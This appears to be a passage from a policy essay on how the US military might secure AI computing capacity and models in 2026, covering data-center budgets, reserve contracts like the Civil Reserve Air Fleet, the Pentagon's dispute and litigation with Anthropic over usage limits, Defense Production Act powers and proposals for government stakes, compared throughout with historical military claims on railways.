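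The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) requests $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The money would pay for regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, some of them next to military commands, for computers in containers that units could take into the field, and for some capacity that contractors own and operate. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment. It is unclear whether this sum includes the $29.5 billion, but it may, since both requests are meant to replace scattered clusters of chips with a single system.

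If each H100 equivalent costs $50,000, including its share of the building, power supply and security, the $29.5 billion would buy 590,000, about a third of the compute that OpenAI used in December 2025. Although small compared with the whole commercial industry's capacity, that fleet would far exceed the demand reported from the war with Iran.

Prussia's army also had its own railway. The Royal Prussian Military Railway opened in 1875 between Berlin and the artillery range at Kummersdorf, about 46 kilometres away, and reached Jüterbog in 1897. Railway troops used it to practise laying track, driving engines and running stations, so that they could repair and operate captured lines. The original line was about a quarter of one percent of the length of Prussia's railways in 1877. In 1914 the ordinary state railways carried the army to the frontier.

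The Pentagon's data centers would do everyday classified work as well as training, so they would replace more commercial capacity than the Prussian line did. Like the Prussian line, they could also give military operators somewhere to practise before they had to use a commercial company's machines.

Congress had not approved the $46 billion by mid-November 2026. It is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass by budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House adopted a budget resolution with $60 billion for defense, but the Senate did not vote on one before the midterm elections (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026). On 12 November, Trump urged Republican senators to pass the full package before Democrats took control of Congress in January. The Republican leader, John Thune, called its chances an "open question" (CBS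 News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defense budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defense, drones and multiyear munitions contracts among the priorities, but not AI data centers. That leaves funding for the data centers insecure, because they have no earlier budget to draw on. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a $4.2 billion procurement line for sovereign AI infrastructure, with no money from the regular budget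 and no funding in the two previous years.

The committee also objects to paying for lasting programs with one-time money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it complains that the Pentagon had committed only half the money from the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed that law. The committee was mainly concerned with weapons, but its argument is at least as strong for computing. If the Pentagon spent $20 billion on chips that it had to replace every five years, it would need $4 billion a year to keep the same capacity, before paying for electricity and staff.

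If the Pentagon builds its own data centers, it would also compete with its weapons suppliers for scarce electrical equipment and electronics, and might raise the prices they pay. Defense firms already complain that data-center builders outbid them for inputs.

### Private data centers on Army land

Data-center developers want Army land, partly because many communities object to the noise and higher electricity bills. Loudoun County in Virginia, a major center of the industry, has stopped taking applications for new data centers for a year, according to Soha, a Vietnamese news site that drew on Business Insider and Futurism.

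The Army has invited companies and investment funds to propose long leases at nine installations, including Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort Rucker, Pine Bluff Arsenal and Tooele Army Depot. It will accept proposals for a power plant, with or without a data center, but not for a data center without its own electricity supply. Earlier, in March, it signed conditional agreements with the investment firm Carlyle for a site at Fort Bliss in Texas and with the data-center company CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

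In return the Army hopes for private investment and backup power for its bases. Soha mentions no right for the Army to use the computers. Without such a right, a tenant could rent every accelerator on an Army base to civilian customers, and the Army would have no better claim on them than on machines elsewhere. Federal law normally requires that the government be able to revoke a lease of military land. But revocation would return only the land, and the Army needs a working data center with its staff and software.

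Even the base's backup power depends on the terms of the lease. If a plant produces 300 megawatts and the data center uses all of it, none is left for the base unless the lease lets the Army cut the tenant's supply. That right to the electricity would in effect also be a claim on the servers, because exercising it would shut some of them down.

The Army could bargain for more. It has something the company needs before construction starts, as a state does when it grants a railway charter, so it can ask the company to accept a duty to serve the military in return. A lease might require the tenant to offer 5 percent of its accelerators within three days of a request, at a price set by an agreed formula. The Army would probably have to accept a lower rent in exchange. Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reports that the House defense spending bill requires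 scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations, which could let Congress ask what the Army gets from them.

### How the Civil Reserve Air Fleet works

Since the early 1950s, airlines have agreed to keep aircraft available to the US military. An airline that joins the Civil Reserve Air Fleet commits specific aircraft and enough crews to fly them. In return, it can compete for the government's peacetime business, such as flying troops between bases and carrying military cargo. An airline that commits more useful aircraft can earn a larger share of some of this business.

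US Transportation Command, which manages military transport, can activate the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in three stages with the defense secretary's approval. Each stage calls up more aircraft. Stage I is for a regional crisis, stage II for a major war and stage III for a national mobilization. The military decides where the flights go and pays for them, but the airlines still employ the crews and maintain the planes. Britain divided the work similarly in 1914, when railway managers ran the trains that the army asked for.

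The military activated stage I in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and moved to stage II in January 1991. It activated stage I again in 2003 for the invasion of Iraq. In August 2021 it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. These planes picked up evacuees at bases outside the country, while military aircraft made the dangerous flights from Kabul. None of these activations reached stage III.

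Cloud providers could make a similar bargain, but the Pentagon has less to offer them. Military charters are valuable to some airlines, especially smaller ones. A large cloud provider can rent almost every accelerator it has to AI developers, so it may not want to risk disappointing them for a government contract. The Pentagon might therefore have to pay directly for the reserve.

Suppose the Pentagon wants 20,000 accelerators on call and each normally rents for $2 an hour. Keeping them idle would cost $350 million a year in lost rent. The provider could instead rent them to civilian customers for $1.60 an hour, on the condition that it could reclaim them in an emergency. The Pentagon would pay the 40-cent difference, or about $70 million a year, and the full price whenever it used the machines. Providers already sell some capacity at a discount in this way, so customers are familiar with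 the arrangement. Customers who lost their machines would have accepted that risk in exchange for the lower price, whereas a developer displaced by a rated order gets nothing.

The discount might have to be larger. A customer can easily interrupt work made up of many small, independent jobs, but a company with a live service or a long training run would want a steep discount to rent capacity that could be interrupted. If most demand came from such companies, the reserve would cost closer to $350 million than $70 million.

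### Proposals for a computing reserve

In 2021, before the current shortage of AI chips, the US government published a plan for a computing reserve, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve*. The plan grew out of a consortium that lent supercomputers to Covid-19 researchers. The consortium had 43 members from government, universities and industry and supported more than 100 projects. But its members had to improvise the arrangements, and the work they took on delayed other scientific research. The consortium also accepted only research that scientists could publish openly, which would rule out most military uses.

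The blueprint names the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the merchant marine as models. A program office would sign agreements with providers, define the events that activate and deactivate the reserve, and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve activation. The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the shared software platform another $2 million.

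The main cost would be buying spare capacity. Experience at federal agencies suggested that the reserve needed 20 percent more computing resources than normal work required. Suppose an agency needs 10,000 processors for its own research and buys 12,000. Its researchers can use all 12,000 in ordinary times. If the reserve takes half of them in an emergency, the researchers keep 6,000, or 60 percent of what they need, so the extra machines only partly offset the loss.

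Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer maker that commented on the idea, wanted to bar members from opting out of an activation if their machines matched an identified need. That would make the reserve dependable but might discourage companies from joining.

The reserve has developed slowly. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, now has a pilot office for it, with the Defense Department and the Army among its members. In August 2024, twenty experts discussed how the reserve would respond to a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in the Pacific Northwest, neither of which involved a war or classified data. IDA, the research organization that ran the exercise, reported in *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) that the experts found that agencies lacked the legal authority to cooperate properly and that the reserve's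 scope was still undecided.

In April 2026, Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major at Georgetown University, argued that the Pentagon should use commercial accelerators for classified work in predefined emergencies. In her article for The Hill, reprinted by QOSHE as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), she opposes stockpiling chips in government data centers, where she says many would sit idle between crises. She wants contracts like those of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet instead. In August, the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed a similar plan, in which the government would certify commercial data centers in peacetime and convert them to classified work in war.

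In May, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked congressional leaders for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and operators under government control (Lehane, 2026). He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, but acknowledged differences between them. The differences are large, because oil keeps for years underground, while unused computing time is lost and stored accelerators fall behind newer models. OpenAI has an interest in the proposal, since the government might use the new machines to run the company's models.

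Lehane's better argument is that AI models improve within months, while new computing capacity takes much longer to build. He points to the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model on a secure system because the machine was already there. The example supports having some secure capacity in place, but it does not show how much the government should own.

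The government can sensibly own the machines it expects to keep busy, because a reserve contract is poorly suited to daily use. Carroll's approach is cheaper for rare peaks. If the military needs 5,000 accelerators on most days and 25,000 for two months every few years, buying all 25,000 would leave 20,000 with little military work most of the time. The Pentagon could lend the spare ones to other agencies, but those agencies would lose them in a crisis.

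### Preparing a data center for classified work

A commercial airliner can carry soldiers with few changes, but a commercial data center needs much more preparation before it can handle classified data. The military now keeps classified work in data centers that are physically separate from commercial networks, often on bases, and staffed only by US citizens. Commercial sites may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security.

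Suppose a provider has promised to turn over a hall of 20,000 accelerators within 48 hours. Civilian customers first have to save their work and stop using the machines, and the provider has to wipe them. Technicians with security clearances then take over the hall. A clearance can take months, so the provider must have enough cleared technicians on staff before the emergency.

The hall also needs an approved connection to the military's classified networks. If the Pentagon has to install cables and encryption equipment after activation, it will miss the deadline. Even at 100 gigabits a second, one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data takes about 22 hours to transfer, and ten petabytes take more than nine days. The military would therefore have to store encrypted copies of large datasets at the site in advance and keep the encryption keys itself.

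Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Some newer accelerators can protect data during processing too. Carroll wants software controls like these to replace physical separation in an emergency, and notes that Google Cloud already uses software controls for sensitive but unclassified government data. She concedes that such controls are not foolproof. The risk may be acceptable for information that loses its value within days, such as a moving ship's position, but much less so for an intelligence agent's identity.

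When the emergency ends, the provider has to wipe the machines again and prove that no secrets remain before civilian customers return. If the military cannot trust the wiping, it may have to keep or destroy some of the hardware, so the contract should set a price for the hardware it keeps or destroys.

A provider could meet every requirement on paper and still fail when the military needed it, because a key did not work or the military's software did not run on its chips. The only convincing test is to switch a real data hall over to military use, run a classified job and hand the hall back. The provider would lose some rent during the test. France's trial mobilization of 1887 likewise used real trains. The 2024 tabletop exercise tested decisions and legal powers but could not reveal such technical faults.

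### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

At the beginning of the war, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf. According to Ma, Deptula considers the attacks proof that data centers are an extension of national power. They show at least that an enemy may target commercial data centers, which is a risk for any plan that relies on them. A reserve contract could increase that risk, because under the law of war a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Civilian customers in the same building would share the risk.

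Spreading the reserve over several sites would help the Pentagon withstand the loss of one. If it needs 20,000 accelerators, it could reserve 5,000 at each of five sites and still have enough after losing one. This works well for running models, since each site can answer requests on its own. Training a large model is harder to divide because the chips constantly exchange results, and slow connections between distant sites delay them.

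Government ownership does not remove this danger either. The Pentagon plans hardened buildings, which may survive a near miss, but it also wants to put computing centers abroad, beside military commands that an enemy already has reason to attack. Sites inside the United States would be safer from most missiles and drones, but troops overseas would need long cables and satellite links to use the computers there.

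### China's mobilization laws

China relies more on legal duties than on contracts. Under its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, once the state has ordered mobilization and its reserves are not enough, it can requisition facilities, equipment and sites from organizations and individuals, who must comply. This wording is broad enough to cover a data center. The authorities must return the property afterwards and compensate owners for direct economic losses. The law resembles Germany's War Services Act of 1873, although the German act dealt with railways in much more detail.

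China's National Defense Transportation Law, in force since January 2017, is closer to the railway laws in that detail. It covers railways, roads, waterways, aviation, pipelines and the post, but not computing. Large transport companies must help form units that can move the armed forces, and planners can build military requirements into civilian transport projects. The army also posts representatives to the railways, who do similar work to the German line commissions.

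The Chinese military practises with some of these civilian assets, for instance by loading army vehicles onto commercial ferries. These exercises can show whether a ramp is strong enough or a crew knows how to stow armoured vehicles. A power to requisition data centers would not by itself provide staff with security clearances, secure connections or software that runs on the owner's chips. It is unclear how far China has prepared commercial data centers for military use.

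## Compelling or owning AI developers

A secure data center is of little use to the military without a good AI model to run in it, and the best American models belong to a few private developers. The government can demand three things from such a company. It can demand capacity, so that the Pentagon comes before other customers for the model the company already sells. It can demand that the company drop contract terms that forbid certain kinds of work. It can also demand a change to the product, such as a new model trained without particular safeguards.

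Armies mostly asked railways for capacity. Railway companies argued about prices, wagons and sidings, and the railway laws had no provision for a company that objected to what the soldiers would do after they arrived. The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, by contrast, was over conditions of use.

### Two refusals and an ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.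 The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in force.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare because he considered it too unreliable for a task where a mistake could kill people. He refused to allow its use for mass surveillance partly because, he argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

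The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. Officials also claimed that Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in the raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but Amodei denied this, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

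Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A company that trains a model knows a good deal about how it fails, although the Pentagon also tests models. But the company has no special authority to decide how far the government may watch its citizens. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argues that Congress should settle such questions, and that the dispute arose because Congress had not settled them.

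Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems when Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Before the meeting, a defense official had told Axios about Anthropic, "We need them and we need them now." Hegseth praised Claude, called the company's concerns understandable and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar its own partners from working with the company, or use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

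Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

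Rozenshtein finds it hard to reconcile the two threats, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. They are not strictly contradictory, because an army can depend on a railway and still fear that its owners will stop the trains. But one of the laws Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and the Pentagon was asking Anthropic, the supposed adversary, for wider use of Claude. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

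A supply chain designation puts pressure on a company through its customers. It is almost the reverse of a military claim, because it gives the military no service. A comparable order against a railway would have barred every arms factory and fodder merchant from using the line for army business until the directors changed their rules.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on 9 March. Former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company, and a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed one supporting the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend one of the designations while it heard the case. The court weighed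 a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every point. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In a four-page memorandum, its entire justification, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But the evidence before Lin showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models and instead cited a lack of trust. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else.

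The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" in that law to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the Pentagon did not have to show malice. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses that the Pentagon considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions.

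Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The difference between the two laws explains much of the split. The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions, although it rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim in the case before it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its argument about tampering with installed models. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning applies to almost any AI developer, since they all train their own models and decide what those models should refuse.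 The defense secretary must still find a risk to national security before designating a company. But a company negotiating over its terms now knows that an honest refusal could lose it every other defense customer.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defense work. It does not extend to the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

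The two sides still describe the dispute differently. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the Pentagon's suppliers could hardly use Claude for their main business. But in Lin's account of the negotiations, the company had agreed to drop everything except the two refusals. A defense bill pending in July would forbid the Pentagon to designate a domestic company for declining contract terms in future disputes, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

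### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Neither court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. Rozenshtein analyzed the question the day after the ultimatum and concluded that the answer depends on the demand.

| Demand | What the developer would have to do | Government's case under the act | Speech objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell capacity | Serve the Pentagon first with its existing model | Strong | Weak |
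| Drop conditions of use | Supply the same model without certain contract terms | Disputed | Uncertain |
| Change the product | Train a model without certain safeguards | Weak | Strongest, but untested |

A government demand for priority access to a developer's computing capacity is easy to justify, since agencies already buy software through rated orders, which take precedence over other orders. The company would not be expressing an opinion by serving one customer before another. Anthropic did not object to providing this access, since it wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

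The government would argue that Claude is the same product with or without the usage policy, because removing the policy changes only the contract and not the weights, the numbers in the model that determine its behavior. The act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for defense. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without these two limits, so the Pentagon would be demanding a new product. It could also cite the regulation that lets a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

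Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause slightly favors the government. But presidents have rarely used allocation, and mostly for physical goods. A judge might hesitate to read the clause as letting the government rewrite a software contract.

The two court rulings would complicate both sides' arguments. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce it technically on the Pentagon's systems. This helped Anthropic in California, but it supports the government's position that removing the policy leaves the product unchanged. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself. This helped the Pentagon, but if the restrictions are in the model, Anthropic has a better argument that removing them creates a different product.

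Retraining is the demand least likely to survive in court. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. Some federal agencies have taken the opposite view. The act's definition of services includes developing "critical technology" items, and the government could describe retraining as development. But the Supreme Court is skeptical when officials claim a vast power under an ambiguous law. It recently used this principle, the major questions doctrine, to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

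The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that courts use to fill gaps. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Defense Production Act expressly gives the government power over companies, so the government would start from a better position than the FBI did, but it would still be asking a company to build something that contradicts the company's own design.

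Retraining also raises the most serious speech objection. If a developer's choices about what its model should say and refuse are editorial decisions, an order to reverse them would compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about how to select and arrange online content are protected speech, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. Training a model is less like ordinary publishing than arranging content is, particularly when the model's output is a list of targets. Lin's First Amendment ruling held that the government may not punish a company for criticizing it, but it does not resolve whether the government may order a company to alter its product.

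The government might not need a clear legal victory. A company that ignored an order would risk criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects it would comply under protest and seek an emergency court ruling. Baker points out that a legal power the government might have can be enough to get an agreement, even if the government never uses it. The threat failed with Anthropic, but other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

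### A railway that refuses one cargo

A hypothetical railway company carries soldiers, horses, food and rifles for the army but refuses poison-gas shells. The army has a charter right to transport, its shells fit the company's ordinary wagons, and the line has room for the train.

Suppose the directors had refused to carry the shells because the line passed through a long tunnel, where a leak could kill the crew and passengers. They would have lost the argument under Article 47 of the German constitution, which made no exception for dangerous loads. In practice, a line commission would have discussed the tunnel before loading, and its railway official could have proposed another route or a night train with no passengers nearby. The company's knowledge would have influenced the decision, but the company would have had no veto. Amodei's warning that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous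 weapons was a similar objection, and a joint technical body could have examined it the same way.

Now suppose the directors refuse because they think gas is an immoral weapon. The wagons are sound, and only the company's rules prevent the shipment. Near the fighting, the German army could have run the train itself and charged the company for it. The Pentagon was in a similar position once Claude was on the Pentagon's own network. Anthropic could not see or stop the military's requests, so its two limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise. An order to drop those limits would have required no extra work from Anthropic's staff.

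The railway comparison fails when a model refuses a task, because a wagon carries any load that fits, while a model may decline work because of how the company trained it. The army could have fitted seals to a wagon in its own workshops, but Anthropic cannot simply patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which takes accelerators, training data and skilled researchers. An order would bind the company, but its researchers could resign, and a reluctant team might produce a worse model without disobeying the order.

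Another supplier can make compulsion or ownership unnecessary. If a second railway runs to the same port and accepts gas shells, the army has little reason to fight the first one in court. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors without such concerns. In February, though, none of them had a model running on the classified systems, and one of Axios' sources thought Claude was ahead in offensive cyber operations. The case for compulsion was therefore strongest in the months before a competitor could take over.

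### Government stakes in AI companies

A government that controlled an AI developer could change the developer's terms of use through its board. But the most concrete ownership proposal of 2026, which came from a developer, was for a small stake.

In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares (reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman suggested that other leading developers do the same. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents. The talks were at an early stage, the plan might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether any other developer would agree.

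Altman said he made the offer to share the gains from AI with the public. The newspaper also described it as an attempt to secure good relations with the administration and ease public anger about data centers and jobs. Government scrutiny had recently forced both OpenAI and Anthropic to delay models.

*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) puts the value of a 5 percent stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. That is about $125 for each person in the United States. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value annually would give each person $5 a year. The payments would grow if OpenAI did well or other companies joined, but at first they would be mainly symbolic. The stake would not give the government control either, since holders of the other 95 percent could outvote it.

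Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants a sovereign wealth fund to own closer to half of each AI company. If those shares carried votes, the fund would have real power, because other investors rarely all vote together. Its managers could then appoint directors, who could rewrite the usage policy without an order under the Defense Production Act. A Sanders appointee could use the same power to tighten the limits that Hegseth wanted removed. State ownership makes a company responsive to whoever governs, and presidents sometimes disagree with their generals.

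Trump also likes the government to own stakes in companies. The government acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by investing $8.9 billion, and Trump later said he should have asked for more. He has called American ownership of stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing".

### Full nationalization and control by small steps

The best-known argument for a much larger state role is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. He predicted that the US government would start its own project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies could not protect such technology from Chinese spies, and that decisions about it belonged in a military chain of command. He allowed that the project might be a joint venture or resemble the Pentagon's relationship with its aircraft makers. The owners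 might then keep title to their companies, which would make the project closer to a takeover than to nationalization.

Also in 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that "soft nationalization" was more likely, with the government gaining control through many separate measures, such as security rules, supervision, contracts and shareholdings, without needing to buy a company. Several events of 2026 fit the prediction. The Pentagon tried to dictate terms of use, and officials discussed taking shares. In June, Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive, and restored it only when the government was satisfied.

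However, these measures do not yet form a single policy. While the Pentagon was expelling Anthropic, other parts of the government were arranging to use its new Mythos model to find security flaws. A court struck down one of the two designations, and the export restriction lasted only weeks. A company that faces several agencies with conflicting aims has less freedom than before, but the government does not direct it as McAdoo directed the American railroads.

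Opponents of nationalization object first that it concentrates power. In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, argued that merging Western AI efforts into one project would probably be harmful, mainly because too few people would control it. Competing developers can expose each other's failures, and dissatisfied customers can switch between them. A single government project would also remove the outside supplier that can refuse an order. Whether that is a loss depends on how much one trusts government lawyers, the courts and the legislature to block the order instead.

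The cost would also be enormous. OpenAI's March valuation was almost 29 times the $29.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for its AI Arsenal. The government would get models, a brand and employees who could leave, but few accelerators, because OpenAI rents most of its computing power. When Prussia bought a railway company, by contrast, it also got the track and engines.

Supporters of a government takeover can reply that superhuman AI is so dangerous in private hands that almost any drawback of a takeover is acceptable. That argument depends on how soon such systems arrive and how badly companies protect them. It also supports strict security rules and government inspection, which cost far less and leave the owners in place.

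### Motives in Prussia and in 2026

Defense was a minor part of the Prussian cabinet's case for buying the railways, and it has little to do with the American ownership proposals either. Altman spoke of sharing profits, Sanders wants public ownership of the industry's wealth, and Trump describes stakes as a good investment. Hegseth and Michael, who have the clearest defense aims, asked for different contract terms and did not propose to buy anything.

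In 1879 Prussia put pressure on the railway companies it wanted to buy. OpenAI made its offer under similar conditions, while officials were examining its models and some Republicans were calling for stricter regulation. In both cases the state also regulated the companies, which makes it hard to tell a voluntary deal from a response to pressure. But Prussian shareholders received a secure income for their shares, and several companies sold during a slump, whereas OpenAI would be giving away part of a fast-growing business in the hope of political goodwill.

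The Prussian cabinet wanted to end private monopoly by buying the railway lines, whereas a fund with shares in today's leading AI developers would profit from their dominance. Its managers, and the voters who received its dividends, would lose money if a new competitor took those companies' customers or a regulator held back a model.

Such an interest can grow, as it did when Prussia's treasury came to depend on railway profits. A 5 percent stake is too small to make the federal budget depend on AI profits in the same way, but owning half the industry might. The Pentagon could then ask for accelerators that the public fund would rather rent to a customer who pays more.

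## Does the railway precedent support defense claims on compute?

The American railroad takeovers are weak legal precedents for defense claims on compute. A legal precedent is a statute or ruling that authorizes an action or binds a court, while a historical precedent only shows what someone did and what followed. Lincoln and Wilson acted under statutes that covered railroads or transportation systems. Their takeovers show that Congress can authorize such an action, but they don't give a president authority over data centers.

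In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a long-standing practice could help define the president's powers if Congress knew about it and never questioned it. But Congress had expressly approved the railroad seizures, so they are poor evidence of what a president may do without its approval.

Biden's 2023 order on AI reporting is a closer legal precedent than military control of railways. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that the order "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. It makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Defense Production Act doesn't cover AI. However, Biden used the act only to collect information, and that doesn't imply the government can also use it to demand a service.

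### Who compares AI with railways

Most writers who compare AI infrastructure with railways write about investment or monopoly rather than war. Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, compares the huge investment, the changes in work and the political backlash. Wooldridge (2025), in *AI’s Future May Be Written in Railroads’ Past*, looks for warnings in the similarities between the two booms. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, asks what would remain after a crash. Railroad investors lost money, but track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and farmers kept much of the benefit. Kshirsagar doubts that abandoned AI chips would be as useful.

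Other writers draw lessons about access from railway history. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recalls that Congress gave western railroads land and thirty-year loans in the 1860s in return for low rates on government traffic. But farmers in towns with a single line could pay up to twice as much per unit of weight for a short haul as others paid for a longer one on a competitive route. Brookings concludes that publicly supported compute should be open to everyone on fair terms. A Vanderbilt paper, which Lockwood criticizes in a set of notes, cites railroads that owned coal mines to argue for separating chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers.

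These arguments do not support giving the Pentagon priority, and a strict rule of equal access would forbid it. Brookings also treats computing capacity as something people can share without using it up, although an accelerator running at full capacity for one customer cannot serve another. If customers did not compete for capacity, the military would have no reason to claim priority.

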